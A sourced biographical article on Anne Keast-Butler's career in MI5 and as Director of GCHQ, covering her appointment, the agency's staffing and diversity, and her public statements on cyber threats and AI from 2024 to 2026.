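# Anne Keast-Butler: from MI5 to Director of GCHQ

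## Her career in MI5, Whitehall and GCHQ before 2023

Anne Keast-Butler is a British intelligence officer who has led GCHQ, the Government Communications Headquarters, since May 2023. She is the agency's 17th Director and the first woman in the post. She was still Director at the start of December 2026, when Martin (2026) quoted her in *GCHQ appoints Paul Chichester as first Tech Fellow*. She came to GCHQ from MI5, the Security Service, where she was second in command.

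Nearly everything on record about her earlier career comes from one short biography, which GCHQ (2023) published on 11 April 2023 with the news of her appointment. It has six sentences, about 120 words, and no dates. Merton College, Oxford, where she studied, has reprinted it with small changes, and London Tech Week's *Anne Keast-Butler*, a later speaker's page, adds no earlier posts. The government's 2017 notice about her predecessor, Sir Jeremy Fleming, was more detailed. *Foreign Secretary appoints new GCHQ Director* dates his move to the Home Office to 2007, his appointment as an Assistant Director General of MI5 to 2011 and his rise to Deputy Director General to April 2013. The dates of Keast-Butler's posts have to come from other records, most of which only narrow the range.

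### The agencies and who oversees them

GCHQ, based in Cheltenham, produces signals intelligence by intercepting and analysing communications and other electronic signals. It also helps protect British systems from attack. Under the *Intelligence Services Act 1994* it may gather intelligence only in the interests of national security, in the interests of the country's economic well-being where people abroad affect it, or to help prevent and detect serious crime. The Director controls its operations and answers to the Foreign Secretary. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which opened in 2016, is the part of GCHQ that deals with the public. It advises companies and citizens on cyber attacks and helps respond to serious ones.

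MI5 works on threats inside the UK and answers to a different minister, the Home Secretary. MI5's *Law and Governance* lists its functions as protecting the country against espionage, terrorism, sabotage, foreign agents and attempts to overthrow parliamentary democracy, safeguarding the economy against threats from abroad, and supporting the police against serious crime. Its remit overlaps a good deal with GCHQ's. They differ mostly in method, since MI5 runs investigations at home and GCHQ supplies intelligence from signals.

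The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament oversees the policies, spending, administration and operations of both agencies. Parliament created it under the same 1994 Act and strengthened its powers in 2013. The committee's *Useful Links* lists other oversight bodies, including the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, which reviews how the agencies use interception and other intrusive powers, and the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the agencies. This oversight does not give the public the names of the agencies' staff.

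### Avowal

Britain keeps most intelligence officers' identities secret while they serve. Some are named through avowal, which *UK appoints new commander of National Cyber Force* (Martin, 2026) described as the formal process for publicly acknowledging an intelligence or security figure's identity. Martin reported that the National Cyber Force, a joint military and intelligence unit that carries out offensive cyber operations, had a new commander in September 2026, but officials were still working through the security considerations before releasing a name. The force's first commander, James Babbage, had been a GCHQ officer for nearly 30 years before his avowal in early 2023.

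The heads of the agencies have become public figures only fairly recently. Stella Rimington, who ran MI5 from 1992 to 1996, was its first chief to be publicly named, as Jess Bowie of Civil Service World recounts. The names of staff below the top are generally still secret. At MI6, the overseas intelligence service, only the chief is publicly named, according to Michigan Public's *Britain's MI6 spy agency names first female chief* (2025). That chief, Blaise Metreweli, earlier held director-level jobs in MI5 and used a pseudonym when she gave an interview from there in 2021. One practical reason for this secrecy is that a hostile service that knows an officer's name can start to trace her travel, her contacts and the people who have given her information, including contacts from many years before.

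Keast-Butler worked under this rule for her whole career before 2023. Gaps in the record would be expected for any officer of her kind, so hers are not evidence of anything unusual about her.

### Mathematics at Merton, then MI5

She read mathematics at Oxford. According to Merton College's *Ms Anne Keast-Butler appointed as Honorary Fellow*, she matriculated, or was formally admitted, in 1988. The college doesn't give the year of her degree, but a three-year course would have ended in 1991.

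Her joining date is unknown, but the early 1990s is a fair estimate. In April 2023, GCHQ referred to "her thirty years in the national security field", which implies a start around 1993. Merton College's *Mertonian Anne Keast-Butler becomes first female Director of GCHQ* (2023) gives "more than 30 years". In a May 2026 lecture, published in full in ThePrint's *Russia scaling up 'hybrid activity' against Europe, from seabed to cyberspace* (2026), she still spoke of "three decades". These are round numbers, and nothing published supports a more exact date.

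Keast-Butler appears to have begun her career in MI5 rather than GCHQ, although she is a mathematician and GCHQ has always needed mathematicians. GCHQ described her earlier time there as a secondment, a temporary posting from which a person normally returns to the home organisation, and the posts it identified on either side of her secondments are all in MI5. In GCHQ's 2023 announcement, she recalled having worked at the agency "a few years ago", and Fleming, who had also come from MI5, said he had worked with her "for decades". "The national security field" is wider than MI5, so she could have started in another department, but no public source places her in one.

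Mathematics is still part of how she presents herself. She spoke "as a mathematician" in *CYBERUK 2024*, her speech to the NCSC's annual conference (Keast-Butler, 2024), and again in the 2026 lecture, where she also looked back on "my own career as a spy". When she became an honorary fellow of Merton, she said she now saw how "the sorts of mathematical theory I studied" there applied to national security problems. Her known posts, however, are operational and managerial, and nothing has been published about her working as a mathematician in government.

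GCHQ disclosed only that she spent her first years in "a number of key operational roles in MI5". Operational work in a security service can mean leading investigations, running agents (people who secretly supply information) or managing surveillance, and it is not publicly known which of these she did. Her early ranks and cases are also secret, so any account that places her on a particular investigation in the 1990s or 2000s is guesswork.

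### Whitehall and the National Cyber Security Programme

At some point MI5 lent her to Whitehall (central government), where she "helped to launch the National Cyber Security Programme". GCHQ did not name the department or her job there.

The programme was a central fund for cyber security, run by a small team in the Cabinet Office. The government announced it in the 2010 defence review, according to *National Cyber Security Programme* by Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign. The government put the funding at £650 million over four years in a ministerial statement of November 2011, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Friday 25th November 2011* (2011). The Treasury added £210 million in 2013. The final figure was £860 million for 2011 to 2016, according to the UK Government's annual report, *The UK Cyber Security Strategy* (2016).

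The fullest outside account is the National Audit Office's *Update on the National Cyber Security Programme* (2014), by the body that audits public spending for Parliament. The programme started in April 2011 with four aims:

- to tackle cyber crime and make the UK a safe place to do business;
- to make the country more resilient to attack;
- to help shape an open and stable internet;
- to build the skills and knowledge that the other three required.

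The Cabinet Office team paid other bodies to do most of the work and reported to the Deputy National Security Adviser. In 2013-14 just under half of spending, £86.6 million, went on the technical capability to detect and defeat the most sophisticated threats. The auditors found the finances well run and progress good overall. They were less satisfied with the help reaching small firms and with the government's slow progress in encouraging cyber exports, though exports had risen by 22% between 2012 and 2013. They also noted that the Cabinet Office could not yet link its many projects to a clear overall benefit.

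The government used the name twice, however. A second National Cyber Security Programme ran from 2016 to 2021 with £1.3 billion. The National Audit Office's *Progress of the 2016-2021 National Cyber Security Programme* lists the founding of the NCSC among the programme's results, and also records that the Cabinet Office launched the programme without first producing a business case. GCHQ did not specify which of the two programmes Keast-Butler helped to launch. It placed her Whitehall secondment in "part of the last decade", and ten years back from April 2023 reaches only to 2013, which would exclude the first launch. If the phrase loosely meant the 2010s, it could be either. The name without dates seems to fit the original programme better, but this is weak evidence and doesn't settle the question.

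If she helped to launch the first programme, she was there when the government set up a dedicated budget for cyber security; if it was the second, she helped to launch the programme that produced the NCSC, which she now oversees. The official claim is only that she "helped to launch" the programme. That means she was one of several people involved, probably in or near the Cabinet Office, and it doesn't justify calling her the programme's architect or crediting her with its later results.

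### Two years at GCHQ

On her other secondment, she spent two years at GCHQ as Head of Counter Terrorism and Serious Organised Crime. The 1994 Act allows GCHQ to work on both, terrorism as a matter of national security and organised crime under its own heading. MI5 leads on terrorist threats inside the UK and relies on GCHQ for intercepted communications, so she was presumably in charge of supplying intelligence to her own service. GCHQ has published nothing on the size of her team, its operations or its results.

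The biography does not give the order of the two secondments. Whitehall probably came first, because the later of the two programme launches was in 2016 and she said in 2023 that she had been at GCHQ "a few years ago". GCHQ would then have been her last posting before she returned to MI5 at board level.

### The top of MI5

She returned to MI5 as Director General Strategy, responsible for "all the enabling functions that support MI5's operational activities". Sir Ken McCallum, now head of MI5, held the post before her. He took it in 2015 and worked on new legislation, the service's finances and its partnerships with MI6 and GCHQ, according to MI5's *Director General*. Keast-Butler's duties may have differed, but the job was clearly about money, law and organisation, unlike the operational posts of her early years. McCallum became Deputy Director General in 2017, so she must have taken the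 strategy post that year or later.

She then returned to operations as Deputy Director General, running MI5's core business. She was responsible for its operational and investigative work and for protective security, which means advising organisations on how to guard their people, buildings and information against spies and terrorists.

Keast-Butler could not have become deputy before 2020, when McCallum left the post to become Director General. She was most likely in post before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, because GCHQ wrote that her work as deputy "included MI5's – and allies' – preparation for and response to" the invasion. She would then have been deputy for between about fifteen months and three years when she left in May 2023.

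The details of the preparation and response are secret, but MI5's legal functions suggest that they concerned Russian espionage, sabotage and covert influence within the UK. The mention of allies is harder to interpret. An MI5 deputy does not command foreign services, so it may mean only that she worked with them. Computer Weekly's *Anne Keast-Butler named as new director of GCHQ* refers only to "the agency's response", which is the safer reading. Britain's wider response, which included weapons deliveries and sanctions, involved much of the government, and nobody has officially credited her with leading it.

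Even as MI5's deputy head, she had not been publicly named. In February 2023, The Record's *Here's who intelligence insiders tip for the next GCHQ director* reported that sources considered the deputy head a strong candidate to succeed Fleming. It described her as a woman with considerable experience in British intelligence but withheld identifying details, in line with a standing request from the Defence and Security Media Advisory Committee, which advises British editors on material that could damage national security. The government made her name public two months later, when it announced her appointment as Director of GCHQ.

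## Her appointment as Director of GCHQ in 2023

### A closed competition

In January 2023, Sir Jeremy Fleming announced that he would step down after almost six years as Director. GCHQ said it would choose his successor through "an internal civil service competition", which it called normal practice. The job listing circulated only among a restricted group that included senior intelligence officials and police chiefs, according to The Record's *Britain’s cyber intel agency GCHQ to start search for new director*. The Foreign Secretary formally makes the appointment, but under a recent change the Prime Minister could veto the proposed candidate and restart the process.

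Simon Case, the Cabinet Secretary and Britain's most senior civil servant, chaired the recruitment. He had briefly worked at GCHQ, and several people connected with the agency had talked of him as a possible applicant, though none of them liked the idea. He ruled himself out. The selection process consisted of a written application, assessments and a final interview.

In February The Record published the names that current and former intelligence officials were tipping. MI5's deputy head came first on the list, without her name. The others were:

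- the deputy head of MI6, a man, also unnamed;
- Thomas Drew, the Foreign Office's director general for defence and intelligence;
- Clare Gardiner, an epidemiologist by background who had held a senior post at the NCSC;
- Gavin Smith, GCHQ's director general for technology;
- Matthew Gould, a former government director of cyber security who was by then running London Zoo's parent charity;
- Chloe Squires, head of the Home Office's Homeland Security Group.

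Smith was the only one of them on GCHQ's board, and the sources doubted that he or Gardiner would apply. None of the sources had any part in the recruitment. They were right that Keast-Butler would get the job, but she was an easy guess, since Fleming had moved to GCHQ from the same MI5 post.

### The announcement

James Cleverly, the Foreign Secretary, announced the appointment on 11 April 2023, with the Prime Minister's agreement. Keast-Butler took up the post in May.

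Cleverly cited her "impressive track record" in helping to counter terrorists, cyber criminals and hostile foreign powers. In GCHQ's announcement, Sir Tim Barrow, the National Security Adviser, called her "the exceptional candidate in a talented field" and said she had experience from across the national security community and the vision to take the agency into the future. Fleming praised her "deep experience of intelligence and security in today's technology-driven world". All three men recommended her for her experience in national security, not for technical expertise. This is more telling than their warmth, which is standard in such press releases.

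In a statement carried by ITV News' *GCHQ appoints Anne Keast-Butler as first-ever female director*, Keast-Butler said she looked forward to building on the changes Fleming had made, and she announced no change of direction. She wanted GCHQ to remain a place "where everyone can perform to their very best". The Record reported that she also praised GCHQ's work over the previous year on the invasion of Ukraine, terrorist plots and ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays).

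### The first woman at GCHQ

GCHQ was founded in 1919 as the Government Code and Cypher School, and its 16 chiefs before Keast-Butler were all men. In January 2023, sources told The Record there was a feeling that the next one should be a woman. The sources had no part in the selection, and no official gave this as a reason for choosing her.

MI5 had its first female head, Stella Rimington, three decades before GCHQ did, and Eliza Manningham-Buller later became the second woman to lead it. MI6 was the last of the three agencies to appoint a woman. On 15 June 2025 the UK Government named Blaise Metreweli as its 18th chief and the first woman in the role (*First ever female MI6 chief appointed*). Metreweli had joined MI6 as a case officer in 1999 and was running its technology and innovation when she was named chief. She was therefore an internal appointment, which GCHQ had not had since 2008.

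### A third director from outside

Iain Lobban, who led GCHQ from 2008 to 2014, was the last Director to have spent his career there, and he was very popular with its staff. His successor, Robert Hannigan, was a civil servant who had specialised in intelligence. The next two Directors, Fleming and Keast-Butler, both came from MI5. The Record's *As GCHQ’s new director takes office this week*, published in May 2023, reported that some people saw her appointment as a symbol of poor promotion prospects inside the agency. Only one of the applicants interviewed was then serving at GCHQ, in a senior technical role.

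Barrow's remarks suggest a case for appointing an outsider, though nobody involved in the choice made it publicly. Much of what GCHQ produces is for other organisations, including MI5, to act on, and a director who has used its intelligence knows what those organisations need. Keast-Butler was also not a complete outsider, because she had already spent two years at GCHQ on secondment.

The argument against is that GCHQ depends on mathematicians, engineers and hackers who could earn far more elsewhere, and who have less reason to stay if they think the top jobs will go to other people. Ciaran Martin, who founded the NCSC and was its first head, told The Record that when he joined GCHQ, the folklore was that technical specialists looked up and "didn't see anybody like them at the top", but that this was no longer true. In his view, some technologists don't want to manage people, but those who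 do can rise. He gave the examples of Paul Chichester and Ian Levy, NCSC specialists who had become directors on the board.

His answer is only partly convincing, because it concerns the level below the Director and one of the two people he cited had already resigned. Levy's move to Amazon worried Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees GCHQ, according to its *Annual Report 2022–2023* (2023). Fleming told the committee that such moves were desirable because they refreshed skills and built ties with industry, and that GCHQ had policies to manage the risks.

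Chichester stayed at GCHQ and in December 2026 became its first Tech Fellow, a new senior post in which a technical expert works across the agency on its hardest problems and its technology strategy. Keast-Butler said the role "ensures our most senior technical expertise can shape the future direction" of that work, according to Alexander Martin of The Record. The appointment leaves open whether a specialist could become Director.

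### The staffing problem she inherited

When Keast-Butler arrived, GCHQ was struggling to hire. The Record reported that the agency had failed to fill more than 460 roles in the year to March 2021. That number appears to be a shortfall against a hiring target rather than a count of vacant posts, since the committee's figures for that year are 377 recruits against a target of 859. The following year, total staff fell by about 1%, to 7,082. According to The Record's *GCHQ shrinks amid recruitment and retention challenges*, this was the first drop in the five years for which the committee had reported GCHQ's recruitment.

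The pandemic was probably one cause. Another was the time it took to join. GCHQ vets its own recruits, and testing their skills, judging their personality and checking their security could take close to a year, by which time some candidates had accepted other jobs. Agency sources blamed slow vetting. A spokesperson replied that the vetting team had met its targets the previous year, but did not say how that compared with earlier years. Later evidence favours the sources' account, as GCHQ cut its recruitment target during both 2022/23 and 2023/24 because of "recruitment and vetting capacity issues", according to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025).

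However, GCHQ could not simply relax the checks. In March 2023, a month before the announcement, a former GCHQ employee attacked and seriously injured an American woman in Cheltenham who was on secondment from the US National Security Agency. The attacker later pleaded guilty to attempted murder. GCHQ called the attack isolated, but the committee said that it and a second incident raised questions about the agency's security culture. The second incident, which is almost entirely redacted in the published report, also left the committee worried about recruitment and vetting.

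In March 2023 the Treasury was mocked for advertising a head of cyber security post at £57,000. Oliver Dowden, the Deputy Prime Minister, admitted that a specialist could earn "five to seven times, if not more" in the private sector. Ciaran Martin said the government could never match such salaries and that it would be "a national scandal" if it tried. From his time in government, he thought one reason people stayed was that some of the work is "inherently interesting".

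He was also less alarmed than most about the shortage of cyber skills. He compared it to the "tax gap", the difference between the tax a country could collect in theory and what it does collect, because both are measured against perfection. He cared most about a few thousand top experts, shared between sensitive government work and industry, and thought the government had by and large kept enough of them. This is a fair reason for caution about the 460 roles, which could have been in any part of the agency. But the published totals do not break down staff by skill, so nobody outside GCHQ can check whether he was right about the agency.

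### The argument over diversity

Women made up 34.6% of GCHQ's permanent staff in March 2022, and 24.1% of the best-paid quarter, according to the agency's pay report (GCHQ, 2022). The overall share had barely changed in years. It was 36% in March 2020 (GCHQ, 2020) and 34.9% in March 2018. There had been more progress in senior posts. The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Women in the UK Intelligence Community* (2015) found that women held 19% of senior civil service posts across the three agencies in 2015. A few years later the figure for GCHQ alone was 35%, according to the *Government response* to the committee's 2018 report on diversity.

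Fleming had made diversity a priority, and some politicians objected. Jacob Rees-Mogg, then a minister, complained to a tabloid about "woke spies" after GCHQ issued advice to its staff on inclusion. He said their job was to protect the country, not to "faff around with this sort of stuff".

GCHQ answered that diversity helps it do that. Jo Cavan, its director of strategy, policy and engagement, told The Guardian that counter-terrorism teams with a better balance of men and women performed better, and called diversity "mission critical". She may well be right, but The Record's accounts of her remarks include no data, and outsiders cannot check how GCHQ measured the teams' performance.

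GCHQ needs people who understand Mandarin, Russian, Arabic, Persian and Korean, which British schools rarely teach. Dan Lomas, an intelligence scholar at Brunel University London, told The Record that few students take languages at university and that some communities are reluctant to work for agencies they suspect of targeting them. In November 2022 GCHQ dropped a rule about the nationality of applicants' parents that had excluded some otherwise eligible people. In response to Rees-Mogg, Lomas said the agencies were trying to recruit graduates who might never have heard of GCHQ or might assume it was not for them, rather than Rees-Mogg himself.

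Keast-Butler continued the diversity policy she had inherited and defended it on the same practical grounds. In her speech to the NCSC's conference in May 2024, she said that GCHQ needed "the right mix of minds" to solve problems that seem impossible. Her predecessor, Jeremy Fleming, had used "a mix of minds" on the agency's careers site, and it also appeared in the 2022 pay report. She noted that she was GCHQ's 17th Director and the first woman in 105 years, and added, "You don't need to be a mathematician to be surprised by those numbers." She called for more recruits from ethnic minorities and more women in science and engineering, and told her audience from the cyber industry that they shared the responsibility.

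### Staffing since 2023

The committee's figures run to March 2024, ten months or so into her time as Director.

| Year to March | Recruits | Original target | Reduced target | Staff at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 377 | 859 | none reported | 7,181 |
| 2022 | 386 | 739 | 588 (probably) | 7,082 |
| 2023 | 586 | 820 | 601 | 7,162 |
| 2024 | 774 | 1,131 | 911 | 7,549 |

The committee published two different targets for the year to March 2022, 588 in one report and 739 in the next, without explaining the change. GCHQ may have cut the target from 739 to 588 during the year, as it also cut its targets during the following two years.

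GCHQ grew by 387 people, or 5.4%, in the year to March 2024. It hired 774 people, twice as many as two years earlier, but missed its target by more than it had the year before, even though the target had been cut. Keast-Butler was only partly responsible for these results. Recruitment had begun to recover before Fleming left, and if hiring takes close to a year, many of the 774 recruits must have applied while he was Director.

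Retention also seems to have improved. GCHQ does not publish how many people leave, but subtracting the growth in staff from the number of recruits suggests about 485 departures in the year to March 2022, 505 in the next and 385 in the year after that. These figures are rough because the staff totals count part-timers as fractions and the recruitment figures may not.

There is less sign of change in who joins. Women made up 41% of applicants in the second half of 2023/24, and GCHQ expected them to make up 39% of joiners in 2024/25. For people from ethnic minorities, the share dropped from 32% of applicants to an expected 17% of joiners. The committee did not explain the drop. Vetting may be part of the reason, since GCHQ had earlier added diversity training for its vetting officers after a study of security clearance refusals among ethnic minority applicants.

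If women made up 39% of joiners and left in proportion to their numbers, their share of GCHQ's workforce would rise by only about half a percentage point a year at the 2023/24 rate of hiring. At MI5, which Keast-Butler had just left, 58% of recruits in 2023/24 were women. Much of the difference probably comes from GCHQ's need for technical staff. In 2021/22 its board set an ambition for women to make up half of all recruits, but 36% of recruits to technical work.

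## Her public statements in 2024 and 2025

On 14 May 2024, a year after taking over at GCHQ, Keast-Butler gave the keynote speech at CYBERUK, the government's cyber security conference, in Birmingham. In *GCHQ and NCSC leaders warn of increasing cyber risk from China*, Sims called it her first major speech as Director. Before that, she wrote a one-page foreword to the NCSC's *Annual Review 2023*.

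### The threats she described at CYBERUK

She began with ransomware, which she called the "most acute and pervasive cyber threat" to British businesses and organisations. She said GCHQ was working with partners to weaken ransomware as a service, in which gangs rent their malicious software to other criminals. A week earlier, the National Crime Agency had named Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, as the leader of the LockBit gang. The NCSC's *Annual Review 2024* (2024) ranked LockBit as the leading ransomware threat worldwide since mid-2022.

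Ransomware made up a fairly small share of the incidents the NCSC classed as "nationally significant", with 18 of 62 in the year to August 2023 and 13 of 89 the following year. The label covers the centre's top three categories of incident, those with serious effects on the country, its economy or essential services. Keast-Butler's word "acute" makes more sense as a judgement about harm than about frequency. Her example in the foreword to the 2024 review was the June 2024 ransomware attack on Synnovis, a company that runs pathology laboratories for the NHS. The attack disrupted thousands of procedures and appointments across six NHS trusts.

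She was more specific about Russia. She said Moscow had once only given friendly hackers and other proxy groups room to operate, but was now "nurturing and inspiring" them and in some cases "seemingly co-ordinating physical attacks against the West", though she gave no examples. The NCSC was more cautious about the hackers, both before and after her speech. In 2023 it described them as acting with or without Russia's backing, and in 2024 it wrote that they were not under "formal or overt state control", although it still held the Russian state responsible. The two accounts are compatible because her claim about coordination concerned physical attacks.

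She spent less time on Iran, which she said remained aggressive online and was building up its capacity for espionage and destruction. She warned against underestimating it just because its methods were not always the most advanced. The NCSC likewise found that Iranian hackers got results with simple techniques such as spear-phishing (sending a message written to deceive a particular person).

She called Russia and Iran immediate threats but China "the epoch-defining challenge", a phrase the NCSC had already used in its 2023 review. She also said that responding to China was GCHQ's top priority and took more resources than any other single mission. She gave no figures for money or staff, so China could still account for a modest share of GCHQ's total resources.

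She cited the hacking of the Electoral Commission, which the NCSC attributes to Chinese state-affiliated hackers and dates to between 2021 and 2022. She also said that China drew on a growing market of private hacking firms and data brokers, and that it wanted to dominate global technology standards within 10 to 15 years. But she favoured working with China on climate change, safe trade and AI safety, and welcomed its signing of the AI declaration agreed at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

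Sims also quoted her as calling China's cyber capabilities "world-class" and saying that it "intends to use them". Neither phrase is in the official text of the speech, which has the milder word "advanced".

### Three aims for AI

She told the conference that GCHQ had three aims for AI: to help build security and safety into AI systems during their development, to understand how adversaries were using AI or planned to use it, and to explore how it could improve GCHQ's own work.

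She had already supported the first aim in her 2023 foreword, where she backed the NCSC's "secure by design" approach. Under this approach, developers build protection into a system from the start instead of adding it later. The NCSC published guidelines on this for AI developers in November 2023. She also wrote in the foreword that AI could make detecting attacks much faster and more accurate, and that developers should consider diversity and ethics at every stage.

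On the second, she listed ways people were already misusing AI. Sex offenders were creating increasingly severe material depicting children, fraudsters were drafting convincing phishing emails, and others were using AI to improve ransomware, break into systems and spread disinformation. She gave no figures. All of these are older kinds of crime or interference, which fits the NCSC's 2023 assessment that AI would at first amplify existing threats more than create new ones, while sharply increasing the speed and scale of some attacks.

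The NCSC's 2024 review gave an example of how that might happen. When a software company releases a security update, attackers try to break into devices that have not yet installed it. Defenders already had less and less time to install updates, and the NCSC expected AI to shorten that time further by helping attackers find vulnerable devices.

Keast-Butler said GCHQ was already using AI "across all parts of the intelligence and security cycle", responsibly and in support of its staff, but she did not describe any particular system. She also said, without giving a measure, that generative AI was advancing "at an exponential rate" and faster than even the people leading its development had expected.

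### The Predict Europe interview

On 22 October 2025 Christopher Ahlberg interviewed her on stage at Predict Europe, a cyber security conference in London. Ahlberg co-founded Recorded Future, which runs the conference and owns The Record, the news site that covered the interview in *UK facing ‘most contested and complex’ threat in decades, warns GCHQ director* (2025). The article disclosed the connection. Recorded Future sells intelligence about cyber threats, so it has some interest in alarming news. This is a reason to check the figures, though not to doubt the quotations.

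Keast-Butler said the threats were among the most "contested and complex" of her 30-year career. Hostile states were cooperating with each other, AI was driving technological disruption, and criminals were finding it easier to carry out attacks for money. Ransomware was still the most acute threat. In her view, the danger from China was not new, but people and companies had become more exposed to it as they came to depend on the internet and data. She said that in August GCHQ and its allies had publicly named three Chinese companies for their role in breaching critical systems.

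In RUSI's *Times Radio with John Pienaar* (2025), a commentator from the defence think tank supported her on ransomware, saying that cybercrime was having a bigger impact on the UK than any hostile state. The Russian state had not directed the year's most disruptive attacks, on the retailers Marks & Spencer and the Co-op and the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover. Espionage works best when nobody notices it, so the visible disruption from these attacks is a weak argument against giving China the largest share of GCHQ's resources.

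### The claim of a fourfold rise

Keast-Butler told the audience that there had been "over four times as many attacks" in the year to September as in the year before, and that the NCSC was dealing with four significant incidents a week. The Record reported the increase as a quadrupling of the most significant attacks.

The weekly figure is right. The NCSC dealt with 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2025, an average of 3.9 a week, which ADS's *UK experiencing four 'nationally significant' cyber attacks every week* (2025) rounded to four. There had been 89 the year before, so the number rose by about 130%, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025) reported.

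| Year to August | Reports received | Incidents handled | Nationally significant | Most severe of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,226 | 355 | 63 | 1 |
| 2023 | 2,005 | 371 | 62 | 4 |
| 2024 | 1,957 | 430 | 89 | 12 |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 | 18 |

The NCSC attributed the jump in reports in 2023 to a change in how it collected the data, so the first figure in that column is not comparable with the rest.

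None of these totals rose fourfold between 2024 and 2025. The most severe incidents increased by a factor of 4.5 over two years, from 4 to 18, but she was explicitly comparing one year with the year before. Most likely she misspoke, saying "four times" when she meant "four a week". The correct numbers had appeared eight days earlier in the NCSC's 2025 review, for which she had written an introduction.

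Even the smaller rise has two possible explanations. The NCSC handled almost the same number of incidents in both years, 430 and then 429, but the share it judged nationally significant grew from 21% to 48%. Attacks may well have become more damaging, and the cases of Marks & Spencer, the Co-op and Jaguar Land Rover suggest that some did. However, a change in how NCSC staff categorised incidents would also have raised the number judged nationally significant, and the two explanations can't be distinguished from the totals alone.

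A single software flaw can also raise the number of nationally significant incidents. In the year to August 2023, 13 of the 62 came from one vulnerability in Citrix products.

Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, made a smaller mistake with the same data. He said "over half" of the incidents his staff handled were nationally significant, but the count was 204 out of 429, just under half.

### Her advice to companies

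In her 2024 speech, Keast-Butler said that cyber security must be a priority for chief executives and boards, especially because private companies own much of the country's critical infrastructure. She returned to this at Predict Europe, asking how much time the board gives to cyber security, who on the board asks the right questions, and how much influence they have over difficult investment decisions.

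She confirmed that GCHQ and the government had written to hundreds of chief executives about this. According to *Prepare to work without IT at all, warns UK cyber chief* (Griffin, 2025), the letters went to leading businesses, including every company in the FTSE 350, an index of large firms on the London Stock Exchange. Four ministers signed them, along with the heads of the NCSC and the National Crime Agency.

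She also advised companies to prepare for an attack that succeeds. She asked whether they had really tested their plans, whether they had copies "printed on paper somewhere", and how staff would communicate if the system they relied on was down. Paper copies are useful because an attack that locks a company's files can also lock its recovery plan. Horne had given much the same advice the week before, when he told every organisation to plan for working without its IT.

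The Record reported these remarks alongside the attack on Jaguar Land Rover, which had effectively shut down the company and its suppliers for more than a month. An independent monitoring centre had just estimated the cost to the British economy at £1.9 billion. Keast-Butler did not name the carmaker in the remarks The Record quoted, but her introduction to the 2025 review had cited the attacks on Jaguar Land Rover, Marks & Spencer and the Co-op as a reminder that the cyber threat has "real-world costs".

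Some evidence supports the basic precautions that the government recommended alongside this. In its letters, it urged companies to use Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme for simple security measures, across their supply chains. In the 2024 review Pat McFadden, then the responsible minister, wrote that businesses with the scheme in place were 92% less likely to claim on their cyber insurance. Firms that seek a certificate are probably more careful than others to begin with, so the scheme can't account for the whole difference. Still, the NCSC says the vast majority of attacks use well-known techniques against commonly understood weaknesses, and simple measures should stop many of them. Keast-Butler gave no comparable figures for board attention or rehearsed plans.

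### Language models and the human in the loop

Keast-Butler also said that staff at GCHQ, MI5 and MI6 had access to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In its report, The Record did not identify the models or say whether staff could use them on secret material. She described AI as part of GCHQ's DNA, "going back to Alan Turing", the mathematician who worked on codebreaking at Bletchley Park during the Second World War.

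Her three priorities for AI were nearly the same as in 2024. She mainly added a clearer purpose for GCHQ's own use of AI, which was to raise productivity and free analysts for more valuable work.

She called automation "really key" and asked where the agency must keep a human in the loop and where it could take people out. A human is in the loop when a person has to check or approve what a system does before it takes effect. She left the question open, and the answer probably differs from task to task. When software searches a large network for unusual traffic, no team could inspect every record, and a false alarm does little harm. Software that wrongly identifies someone as a suspect could seriously harm that person, so the case for a human check is much stronger.

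GCHQ judged that AI would be a net benefit to cyber security because computers can spot anomalies "that the human eye will miss". Keast-Butler said "we will get there", but she expected progress to be "bumpy", with periods when "the bad guys get the upper hand" because they could use tools that GCHQ's ethical approach ruled out.

The argument about anomalies is sound, but detecting an attack is only part of defence. Organisations also have to fix their weaknesses, and many were slow to do so. Horne described a "clearly widening gap" between the threat and the country's defences in the NCSC's *Risk facing UK widely underestimated*, which previewed his first major speech. He said organisations needed to do much more to put the NCSC's advice into practice. Keast-Butler's forecast would also be hard to prove wrong, because it had no dates and no measure of who was ahead, and any run of successful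 attacks could count as one of the bumps.

### Honours

Keast-Butler became honorary colonel of the Joint Service Signal Unit in December 2024, a ceremonial role with no command. She is also an honorary fellow of Merton, her old college, and Computer Weekly included her in its 2025 list of influential people in UK technology.

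## The 2026 Bletchley Park lecture and what followed

On 27 May 2026 Keast-Butler gave GCHQ's first Annual Lecture at Bletchley Park, the agency's wartime home. ThePrint published the full text. According to Security Matters, GCHQ plans to hold the lecture every year so that its Director can set out the threats the agency sees and its response. She spoke to computing experts, diplomats, journalists and officials, and covered more ground than in her earlier talks at cyber security conferences.

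### Why she spoke

She said that heads of intelligence agencies rarely speak in public and that she was doing so because the country was at "a moment of consequence". Such speeches have become less rare, though, and she said the heads of MI5 and MI6 had both spoken at the end of 2025.

Her model was Alastair Denniston, GCHQ's first head. In January 1939 he wrote to Newnham, a women's college in Cambridge, asking it to identify its best talent, and months later he moved his operations to Bletchley. Keast-Butler admired his foresight and his use of partnerships, and she spent much of her lecture urging companies to prepare in the same way.

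Her gravest claim was that the risk of miscalculation is "as high as I've ever seen it". She did not say whose miscalculation she feared. UK Defence Journal took her to mean miscalculation between states, which fits her description just before of "a space between peace and war". In that space, a government may cut a cable or hack a power company, wrongly assuming that the other side won't treat it as an act of war. She gave no evidence, and any evidence is probably secret. Her comparison covers only her three decades in national security, which probably began just after the Cold War, so it does not include the nuclear crises of 1962 or 1983.

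### AI as an "unstoppable force"

Keast-Butler called AI "an unstoppable force with great opportunity", but also "a force with risks". She said that companies were releasing models ever faster and that AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, were becoming more sophisticated. She offered no argument for calling AI "unstoppable". If it is, governments cannot slow it down and can only decide how to use it and how to protect themselves.

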